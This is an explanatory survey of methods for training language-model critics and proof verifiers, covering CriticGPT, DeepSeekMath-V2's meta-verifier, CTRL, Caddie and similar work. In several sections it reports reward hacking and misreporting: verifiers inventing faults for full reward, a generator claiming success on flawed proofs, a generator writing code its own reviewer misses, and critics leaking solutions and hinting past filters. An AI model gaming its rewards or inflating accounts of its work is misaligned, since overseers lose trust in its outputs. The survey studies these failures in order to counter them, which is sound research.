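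The labels may be wrong too. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed proofs that the benchmark marked as correct but a model rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips, and two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. A builder should therefore read a sample of apparent false alarms before training a critic to avoid them, since some may be real faults, and whether others count as faults may depend on how strict the critic is supposed to be.

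### Why sampling more critiques is not enough

The easiest way to raise recall is to ask for more critiques and reject an answer if any of them reports a fault. If one critique catches a fault 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, eight independent ones have these chances of doing so at least once:

$$1-(1-0.30)^8 = 0.94 \qquad 1-(1-0.05)^8 = 0.34$$

The eight critiques catch 94% of flawed answers but wrongly reject 34% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, they reject 94 flawed answers and about 303 sound ones. Only 24% of the rejections are correct, compared with 40% for a single critique.

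A majority vote among critiques doesn't solve this. With the same figures, at least five of eight critiques would catch a given fault only 6% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely changed verification accuracy, but that rejecting a proof after any reported flaw steadily improved accuracy.

If critiques made independent errors, requiring two out of eight to report a fault would work much better, catching 74% of flawed answers with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. But critiques from one model, like its votes, tend to be wrong on the same answers.

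Kong and colleagues' results show how strong this dependence can be. A single pass of their trained verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. When they required all eight passes to accept a proof, the verifier accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. If the passes had been independent, it would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs and almost no invalid ones. The extra passes therefore rejected fewer valid proofs than independent passes would have, but they also caught fewer invalid ones.

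Changing what each critique examines can help more than repeating the same critique. Huang and colleagues have a model check the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, stopping as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

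*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. A model checks each module, and another model call then decides which reported problems matter. Pooling more runs still tended to raise recall and lower precision, but the method produced fewer false errors per proof than direct checking. On contest proofs, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. On research papers with known errors, the modular method also found more of the errors than direct checking. The false-error counts for these papers are upper limits, since the benchmark lists only the errors the papers' authors disclosed.

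Strict checking can be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open mathematical problems, reports that a verifier using GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and that experts confirmed all 17. This result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, which would matter if the verifier's verdicts were used as a training reward.

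### CriticGPT and bugs inserted on purpose

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to help people review code from ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had to decide how to reward it. People often disagreed about which of two critiques was better and could not easily tell whether a critique had missed something important. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs, so that each piece of code had at least one known fault.

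The contractors added bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it during a review. In one example, they replaced code that made $n$ separate lists with code that made $n$ references to the same list, so changing one would change them all. They could run an existing critic on the edited code, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

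Each contractor then compared three model critiques with one based on the contractor's own description of the bugs. They rated each critique overall and on whether it caught the inserted bugs, missed other serious problems, contained trivial complaints or invented a problem. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. Critics trained only on unmodified code performed much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent without a known bug.

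Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues added a search at the time of use. The program makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the best two, and repeats the process for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

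Raising $\lambda$ favours a longer, more thorough critique with more doubtful claims. The developer can adjust $\lambda$ without retraining the critic.

#### Comparisons with people and human-AI teams

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs that a person had already caught in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, which were harder to spot and more severe on average. However, the comparison did not include natural bugs that nobody had caught.

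In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Raters preferred these team critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs, though still more than people working without it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that the critic had invented.

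McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the critic selected the first group, but the result suggests that the critic's training was useful beyond code.

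CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition programming problems. The contractors saw two solutions, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution, and they suspected that the critic needed more compute to find such subtle errors. They also did not test whether training ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would produce better code. The evidence therefore supports using CriticGPT to assist reviewers more strongly than using it as a source of training reward.

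### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

By December 2025, OpenAI had a more capable reviewer in everyday use, checking pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the reviewer as part of the company's Codex coding models.

They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to maximise

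$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost or saving. Suppose that fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If the fault is a typo that would cost only five minutes later, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. The formula therefore allows a security warning at a level of confidence that would be too low for a comment on style.

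Developers can adjust this balance by telling the critic to report only the most serious and certain faults, every possible fault, or something in between. Better information can improve both precision and recall. Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, so it could check how a change affected other files and test suspected faults before reporting them. In human evaluation on open-source projects, GPT-5 with this access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

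A critic used in training needs different settings. Trębacz and colleagues let their checks be oversensitive during training, when catching as many errors as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. This fits Elasky and colleagues' argument about the harm of approving wrong answers. But a generator that adapts to an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious code, and the checker can reject so many sound answers that its rewards carry little information.

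Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures are good evidence that people find the reviewer useful, but they don't measure its precision. A developer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one because the fault is unimportant.

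Even experts find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments on her own code and learning only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. She also warned that developers were starting to treat a clean review as proof that their code was safe. Recall therefore still matters, even though developers will rarely notice the faults a reviewer misses.

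The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and the generator could learn to write code that the reviewer won't flag. Trębacz and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on human-written and Codex-written code. When they reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its recall of known faults fell faster on Codex-written code. The test used only faults people had already identified, so it couldn't measure how many both the reviewer and the developers had missed.

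### Combining critiques from several models

CriticGPT needed human ratings, which are expensive to collect. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a procedure called MultiCritique. Four models separately list the faults in an answer, giving each fault's location and severity and suggesting a correction. GPT-4 then sorts their claims into seven quality categories, discards or corrects the bad ones, and merges the rest into one critique. The four models don't discuss the answer, because Lan and colleagues found that models were easily influenced by each other's critiques, which could make the critiques less varied.

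Lan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the 32,100 merged critiques. For reinforcement learning, they also needed pairs of better and worse critiques. They first ranked critiques by the number and severity of the flaws GPT-4 had found in them. Four small models then each used every critique to revise the original answer eight times. Lan and colleagues kept a pair only if the higher-ranked critique also led to better revisions on average.

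On CriticEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 scores critiques from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 3.73 to 5.71 after imitation and to 6.07 after reinforcement learning. Without the revision filter, reinforcement learning lowered the score to 4.84. GPT-4's judgments of which critique was better were evidently too unreliable to use on their own.

Having several critics helped less. In a separate comparison, a model trained on merged critiques scored 5.17 and one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored 5.07. Merging also did better on other measures, including the pass rate of revised mathematics and code (20.9% compared with 18.4%). Since GPT-4 both sorted the critiques and marked this part of the benchmark, the scores may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4's preferences. A builder with a limited budget could reasonably start with one strong critic and spend the savings on checking its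 claims.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the reward for inventing faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, trains a verifier to find faults in proofs and then uses the verifier's scores to train a proof generator. Rewarding correct final answers works poorly for proofs, because flawed reasoning can reach a right answer and many proof problems have no final answer to check.

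They began with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives its own score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, its reward is

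$$R_{\text{format}} \times (1-|s'-s|)$$

The first term is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. If an expert scored the proof 0, the verifier earns a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1.

This reward has a serious gap because it depends only on the verifier's score. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier could overlook this, falsely object to a correct step elsewhere, and still earn the full reward by scoring the proof 0. Unlike the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, it would not have to persuade a judge.

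#### How the meta-verifier closes the gap

Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analysis. Experts first scored a set of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes them inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit them. The verifier's reward becomes

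$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times (1-|s'-s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier identifies the objection in the example as false, $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0 and the verifier receives no reward, even though its score for the proof is correct.

The meta-verifier does not look for faults that the verifier missed. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. The score part of the reward covers that case, because a verifier that gives a wrong proof a score of 1 gets no reward for that score. Multiplying the terms therefore penalises both missed and invented faults. This works less well when a proof has several faults, since a verifier can report one fatal error, miss another and still earn the full reward.

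With this reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the scores the verifier gave the proofs remained as accurate as before. Because training rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, some of the improvement could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's errors. Shao and colleagues don't report expert ratings of the analyses before and after training, which would have settled this.

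#### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train the generator. They noticed that the generator could improve a proof after outside criticism, but when they asked it to assess its own work, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore required it to follow each proof with an analysis and a score, and rewarded both parts:

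$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\right)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment. If $s'$ is now the score the generator gives itself, then

$$R_Z = (1-|s'-s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows several cases, assuming the format is correct. "Wrong" and "right" mean that the verifier gave the proof 0 or 1.

| Proof | Generator's assessment | Calculation | Reward |
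|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Admits that it is wrong and names real faults | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Claims that it is correct | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Admits that it is wrong but invents the faults | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Minor errors | Gives itself 0.5 and names the errors | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Claims that it is fully correct | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
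| Right | Assesses it accurately | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |

The generator receives some reward for correctly reporting that its proof is wrong, but much more for fixing it. This gives it an incentive to find and repair faults before it finishes.

The reward favours claiming success even when the generator is only modestly confident in its proof. Suppose a proof has probability $p$ of being right and is otherwise wrong, and the analysis gets full marks whenever its score is right. Claiming that the proof is correct has an expected reward of $p$, while calling it wrong has an expected reward of $0.76p + 0.24(1-p)$. The first is higher whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so one favourable self-assessment is not enough for a user who needs near certainty.

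#### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, the errors in its proofs become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Experts take a long time to label these proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of each new proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments, and the fault counts as real if most of them confirm it.

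If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reported fault survives in any analysis, the label is 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this can work better than repeated critique alone. Suppose each of eight critiques again catches a fault 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and a meta-verifier confirms 90% of real faults and 10% of invented ones. If errors are independent, rejecting a proof whenever the meta-verifier confirms a fault catches 92% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 4% of sound ones. Without the meta-verifier, 34% of sound proofs would be rejected. These rates are hypothetical, but the meta-verifier only needs to be reasonably good at recognising false objections, which is usually easier than finding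 a subtle fault from scratch.

The automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. The main danger is faults that the verifier always misses, because a proof with such a fault gets the label 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept it as correct.

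#### Competition results and who graded them

Some of the reported results depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. The final verifier marked proofs for 91 in-house problems, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. The same verifier marked the model's proofs for 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scores rose as the model assessed and revised its work up to seven times. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this line of verifiers, so the comparison with other companies' models may favour it.

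Mathematical experts graded the main competition results, which are therefore stronger evidence.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

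The first two scores reached the gold-medal standard, and the highest human score on the Putnam was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google's Gemini Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. The other models' scores came from the benchmark's creators, so different people graded the systems.

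The competition results also required far more computation than a single draft and revision. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses. It then selected the 64 best proofs and revised each one eight times, using a different analysis each time and favoring analyses that reported faults. The search continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Every problem that the experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. This is encouraging evidence of the verifier's precision when it accepts a proof, though the three competitions contain only 24 problems.

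These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the meta-verifier rather than the generator's training or the large search. Kong and colleagues tested this more directly on 94 proofs held out from training. A verifier rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its explanation rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The difference is modest for such a small test, but it suggests that checking a critic's reasons can also improve its verdicts.

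Changing the balance of the training data had a larger effect. When Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the verifier rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. They then used experts' corrections to repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and added the repaired versions as valid examples. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. A critic trained mostly on faulty work can learn to report faults in sound work, so its training data should include many difficult answers that are correct.

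## Training a critic whose advice improves the revision

A critic can judge answers accurately without helping the generator improve them. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, as a critic by having it imitate about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, its verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the original Qwen model solved only 15.0% of the problems after revising its answers with this critic's advice, compared with 14.4% on its first attempt. The critic often reached the right verdict through shallow reasoning, and its comments tended to locate an error without explaining how to fix it.

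### Rewarding a critique through the revision

The remedy is to reward the critic for how good the generator's revisions are, as Kim and colleagues do, so that nobody has to specify what a good critique looks like. A fixed generator revises the same draft once for each of several critiques, a validator or judge scores the revisions, and GRPO reinforces the critiques whose revisions scored above average.

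This reward is noisy because revision involves chance. If a critique gives the generator a probability $q$ of revising correctly, and the reward is the share of $N$ revisions that are right, then the reward has

$$\text{mean} = q \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

Suppose one critique gives the generator a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%. With one revision each, the better critique earns the higher reward 36% of the time, the worse one 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Training still favours the better critique on average, but it needs many examples. Sampling more revisions per critique reduces the noise but requires more generator calls.

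Tang and colleagues used eight revisions per critique and combined two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}$$

The first term is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the eight revisions that are right, but it counts only when the draft was wrong and the critic called it wrong. $\lambda$ is 0 for the first 600 training steps, to save compute, and 1 for the next 300.

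Revision raised Qwen's AIME accuracy to 18.5% after the first phase and to 21.2% after the second. When the second phase continued to reward only verdicts, accuracy reached 19.6%. The revision reward therefore helped, but rewarding verdicts accounted for most of the improvement. One reason may be that the generator revised an answer only if the critic called it wrong, so better verdicts prevented unnecessary revisions.

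### CTRL: a critic for a fixed code generator

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to programming in a method called CTRL. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic was trained. It received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The tests were used only for training, so afterward the critic had to find faults by reading the code.

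An untrained critic's comments rarely lead to a passing program, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began by running each draft and giving the model a hint based on the result. For example, they told the model to suggest starting again if the draft failed every test, and gave it the error message and test details if the draft failed only some. The model wrote critiques using these hints, and they then trained the critic to write the same critiques without them.

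The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Source of the critique | Final programs that pass | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic shown the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
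| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After imitation training, the critic's feedback led the generator to fix more programs, but the generator also broke 38% of its correct programs when revising. Reinforcement learning cut that to 11%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement between the two stages. The trained critic, reading the code without test results, also did as well as the untrained critic did with them.

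CTRL's best-known result is a relative gain of 106.1%, from 7.88% to 16.24% after five rounds. This gain is large because the generator started low. Five rounds can also take eleven model calls, while the baseline takes one. It is fairer to compare CTRL with other critics over the same number of rounds. The untrained Qwen critic reached 9.21%, and GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, reached 12.48%.

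The CTRL critic could also help a generator it had not trained with. Over five rounds, it raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 25.45%, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own code left the score unchanged. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, the untrained Qwen critic helped more, raising GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 35.54%, compared with 34.11% for the CTRL critic.

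### What each reward gets wrong

Tests make it easy to score a revised program, but a revised story needs a judge, and the builder has to decide what to show it. If the judge sees only the draft and the revision, it can credit the wrong cause, as the tests could with the median function. It may reward perceptive advice that the generator can't carry out if it reads only the critique.

| What the judge scores | What it may wrongly reward | What it may wrongly reject |
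|---|---|---|
| The critique alone | Convincing advice that the generator can't use | Useful advice that looks unimpressive |
| The revision alone | Any comment that precedes an improvement the generator would have made anyway | Sound advice, if the generator makes an unrelated mistake |
| Both together | Advice that the judge wrongly credits with an improvement | Sound advice that is too difficult for this generator |

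Kim and colleagues score both together with a reward called TAISCORE. Before giving its overall score, their judge gives four diagnostic ones:

- Validity: whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable.
- Adherence: whether the generator followed it.
- Targeted gain: whether the aspect it criticised improved.
- Faithfulness: whether the critique and revision still fit the original instruction.

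Only the overall score is used as the reward. The diagnostic scores make the judge address each question before giving the overall score, and they let researchers see why a critique scored badly.

### Updating the critic and generator in turn

Kim and colleagues train the critic and the generator together for three rounds. In each round, they update the critic with GRPO, using four critiques per draft, and then update the generator with DPO. A judge that can't see the critiques compares revisions with their drafts, and the DPO training pairs come from 2,000 of the revisions the judge prefers.

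The generator and critic were both Qwen3-8B. The next table shows the generator's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, after it trained on revisions guided by different critics.

| Critic that guided the revisions | Generator's score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for the critique alone | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for the revision alone | 75.63 |
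| 8B, rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| 8B, rewarded with TAISCORE, alternating updates | 76.72 |

The trained 8B critic beat an untrained critic, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters. But gpt-oss-120B was also the judge that supplied the 8B critic's rewards, so the smaller critic had learned from the larger model's judgments. Of the total 4.39-point gain, the untrained 120B critic produced 3.08 points, training a critic with TAISCORE added 0.55, and alternating the updates added 0.76. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated samples from the same trained models, but Kim and colleagues did not measure variation between training runs.

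Human readers gave clearer support for alternating the updates. On 50 prompts, the majority of three readers preferred the alternating version's response 36 times and the single-stage version's 5 times, with 8 ties.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by having the original generator revise the same drafts with different feedback. Revising without any critique raised the score by 0.97 points, and revising with a generic critique raised it by 1.01. A TAISCORE-trained critique written for a different draft raised it by 0.55, and one written for the draft being revised raised it by 2.78. About a third of the apparent benefit of critique therefore came from making a second attempt. Any builder can easily run these controls before training a critic.

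The best critic depended on the generator. Critics trained with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B brought the Qwen3-8B generator to 74.62 and 75.08, both below its score with the untrained 120B critic. Anyone who replaces the generator should therefore check whether the old critic is still worth using.

### Advice in the middle of a task

Agents are models that carry out a task in steps, such as searching for information and reading the results. If a critic comments only after an agent has finished, the agent may have no chance to recover from an early mistake. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) presents Caddie, a method for training critics that advise an agent while it works.

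During training, Caddie stops a frozen agent at a random step and samples 16 critiques of its work so far. The agent then continues from that point with each critique, and the critic receives a reward if the agent completes the task. One continuation per critique worked about as well as five. In use, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

On MuSiQue, with 20 passages to search, a Qwen3-4B agent answered 21.56% of questions correctly without a critic and 46.88% with a trained 4B critic. Accuracy was only 23.25% with the same critic before training, and 29.13% with Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot, as the critic. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead, the trained critic raised accuracy from 10.38% to 21.13%, only slightly above the 19.19% reached with Kimi K3 as the critic.

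The critic also raised the accuracy of three larger agents it had not trained with, by 9 to 13 points with supplied passages and by 1 to 6 points with Wikipedia. Kimi K3 itself rose from 38.56% to 51.00% with supplied passages. Some of these gains may come from better timing rather than better reasoning, since the agents had limited context and their answers had to match a reference exactly. On a separate set of web research questions, one of the larger agents benefited most from advice to stop searching and answer.

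Training the agent would have been at least as effective as training a critic for it. A Qwen3-4B agent trained directly on MuSiQue scored 49.69% without a critic. A new critic trained for this agent raised its score to 63.56%, while the critic trained for the original agent raised it to only 51.69%. Critic training therefore seems most useful when developers can't change the agent or when more training no longer improves it.

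GRPO can reinforce advice that is worse than none, because it compares critiques with one another. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time unaided, 20% of the time after one critique, and 40% after another. GRPO would reinforce the second critique even though it lowers the agent's success rate. Polezhaev and colleagues instead measured each critique against the agent's unaided success rate. This version improved faster at first but later fell behind, though the test used only 20 tasks, too few to settle which is better.

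*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train a small adviser for a model that the builder can't modify. The adviser can train with a cheap model and then advise an expensive one.

Critics can also be trained with a reward for the critique itself instead of the task outcome. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics for coding agents to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, then applied DPO to pairs of critiques that a judge had ranked for correctness and clarity. Their 4B critic raised six agents' resolution rates on real software issues by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Imitation added 1.2 to 14.4 points over the untrained critic, and DPO added another 0.6 to 5.0. Rewarding the critique alone worked well, though the critic also had a very strong model to imitate.

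### When the critic writes the solution

A critic trained with outcome-based rewards can exploit them by solving the problem itself and letting the generator copy the solution. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly supplied solutions that the generator only had to follow.

The reward encourages the critic to write out solutions instead of giving advice. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a draft, and the reward for each is the average score of several revisions that follow it. Two critiques contain general advice, after which half the revisions are right, so each gets 0.5. Another contains a complete, correct solution, which the generator copies every time, for a reward of 1. The last contains a complete but wrong solution and gets 0. The GRPO advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and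 −1.41, so training reinforces the correct solution, suppresses the wrong one and neither reinforces nor suppresses the advice. With enough repetition, the critic becomes a problem-solver and the generator copies its answers.

A critic gets a higher average reward for solving the task than for advising whenever its own solutions are right more often than the revisions that follow ordinary advice. The incentive to solve is strongest on tasks the critic can finish in one pass, such as a mathematics problem or a short program. It is weaker, but still present, when the agent still has to gather information. Polezhaev and colleagues instructed their critic not to answer questions, yet in one research task it told the agent to return the exact title of a paper that the agent had already found. In a customer service task, it named the function to call and the item number to enter.

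#### How to detect copying

A builder can first measure what share of critiques contain a final answer or a complete program, and check whether it rises during training. The builder can also extract the critic's solutions and score them. If they are right as often as the revisions, the generator is contributing nothing. Another test is to remove the answers and code from the critiques and have the generator revise again. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the generator had been copying, although some useful advice needs to quote a line of code.

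Swapping critiques between drafts, as Kim and colleagues did, does not detect whether the generator is copying a solution from the critique, because a copied solution, like a real critique, helps only with the problem it was written for. Success with a new generator is also weak evidence that the critic gives useful advice, because any competent model can copy. Stronger evidence would be revisions that are right more often than both the critic's own solutions and the new generator's unaided answers.

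These tests matter for interpreting CTRL, since a critic can write a complete contest program in one pass. Revised programs were less similar to their drafts with the CTRL critic than with self-critique, with similarity scores of 0.313 and 0.482. Xie and colleagues suggest that the CTRL critic was more likely to recommend major changes, but copying a program from the critique would produce the same pattern. The 106.1% gain shows that the trained pair writes better programs, but not how much of the improvement came from criticism and how much from a critic that had learned to program better.

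The evidence for Caddie is somewhat stronger. Direct training brought a model the size of its critic to 49.69% on MuSiQue, so the critic may have learned to answer the questions itself. But with critics of this size, one larger agent reached 55.94% and the directly trained agent reached 63.56%. Both scores are well above 49.69%, which suggests that the advice added something to what either model could do alone. Testing the trained critics alone on the same questions would settle whether it did.

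#### Why copied answers make poor training data

If accuracy is all that matters, copying may be harmless, though training one model to solve the problems would be simpler. Copying does more damage when the builder trains the generator on the revisions. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the effects of the critique and the answer. In its method, CriticOPD, a teacher model sees the correct answer and lists the errors in a smaller model's wrong solution. The smaller model sees both the critique and the answer while it rewrites everything after the last error. It then trains on the rewritten part without seeing either.

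With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.65% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.08% for similar training without critiques. Withholding the answer lowered the average by only 0.85 points, but withholding the critique and keeping the answer lowered it by 5.90 points, below the 50.08% baseline. This larger drop probably occurred because the model learned to state answers without deriving them. A complete worked solution might be less harmful than a bare answer, but the experiment didn't test one.

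However, most of the gain seems to have come from simply rewriting the solution, rather than from specific criticism. Replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback reduced the gain by only 1.46 points.

#### How to discourage copying

Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the solution before training their critic to imitate the rest. Gandhi and colleagues had their critic imitate a model they had instructed to give only high-level guidance, without specific commands or code changes. Both precautions affect the critic's initial behavior, but if reinforcement learning later rewards successful revisions, the critic still has an incentive to leak the solution. A developer can also withhold the reward from any critique that contains the solution. The critic may then learn to hint at it in ways the filter misses, so someone still needs to read a sample of its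 critiques.

### Teaching the generator when to change its answer

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator instead of the critic, using criticism that contains no information about the problem, so the generator has nothing to copy. The generator answers a science question and then receives a stock response that challenges the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check. The response's tone is chosen at random, so the generator has to re-examine its own reasoning to decide whether to change its answer.

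ReCrit's reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These weights make the generator more cautious about switching than a reward for the final answer alone. Let $p$ be the probability that its first answer is right, and $s$ the probability that switching fixes a wrong answer. Switching has the higher expected reward when

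$$1.1\,s\,(1-p) > 1.6\,p$$

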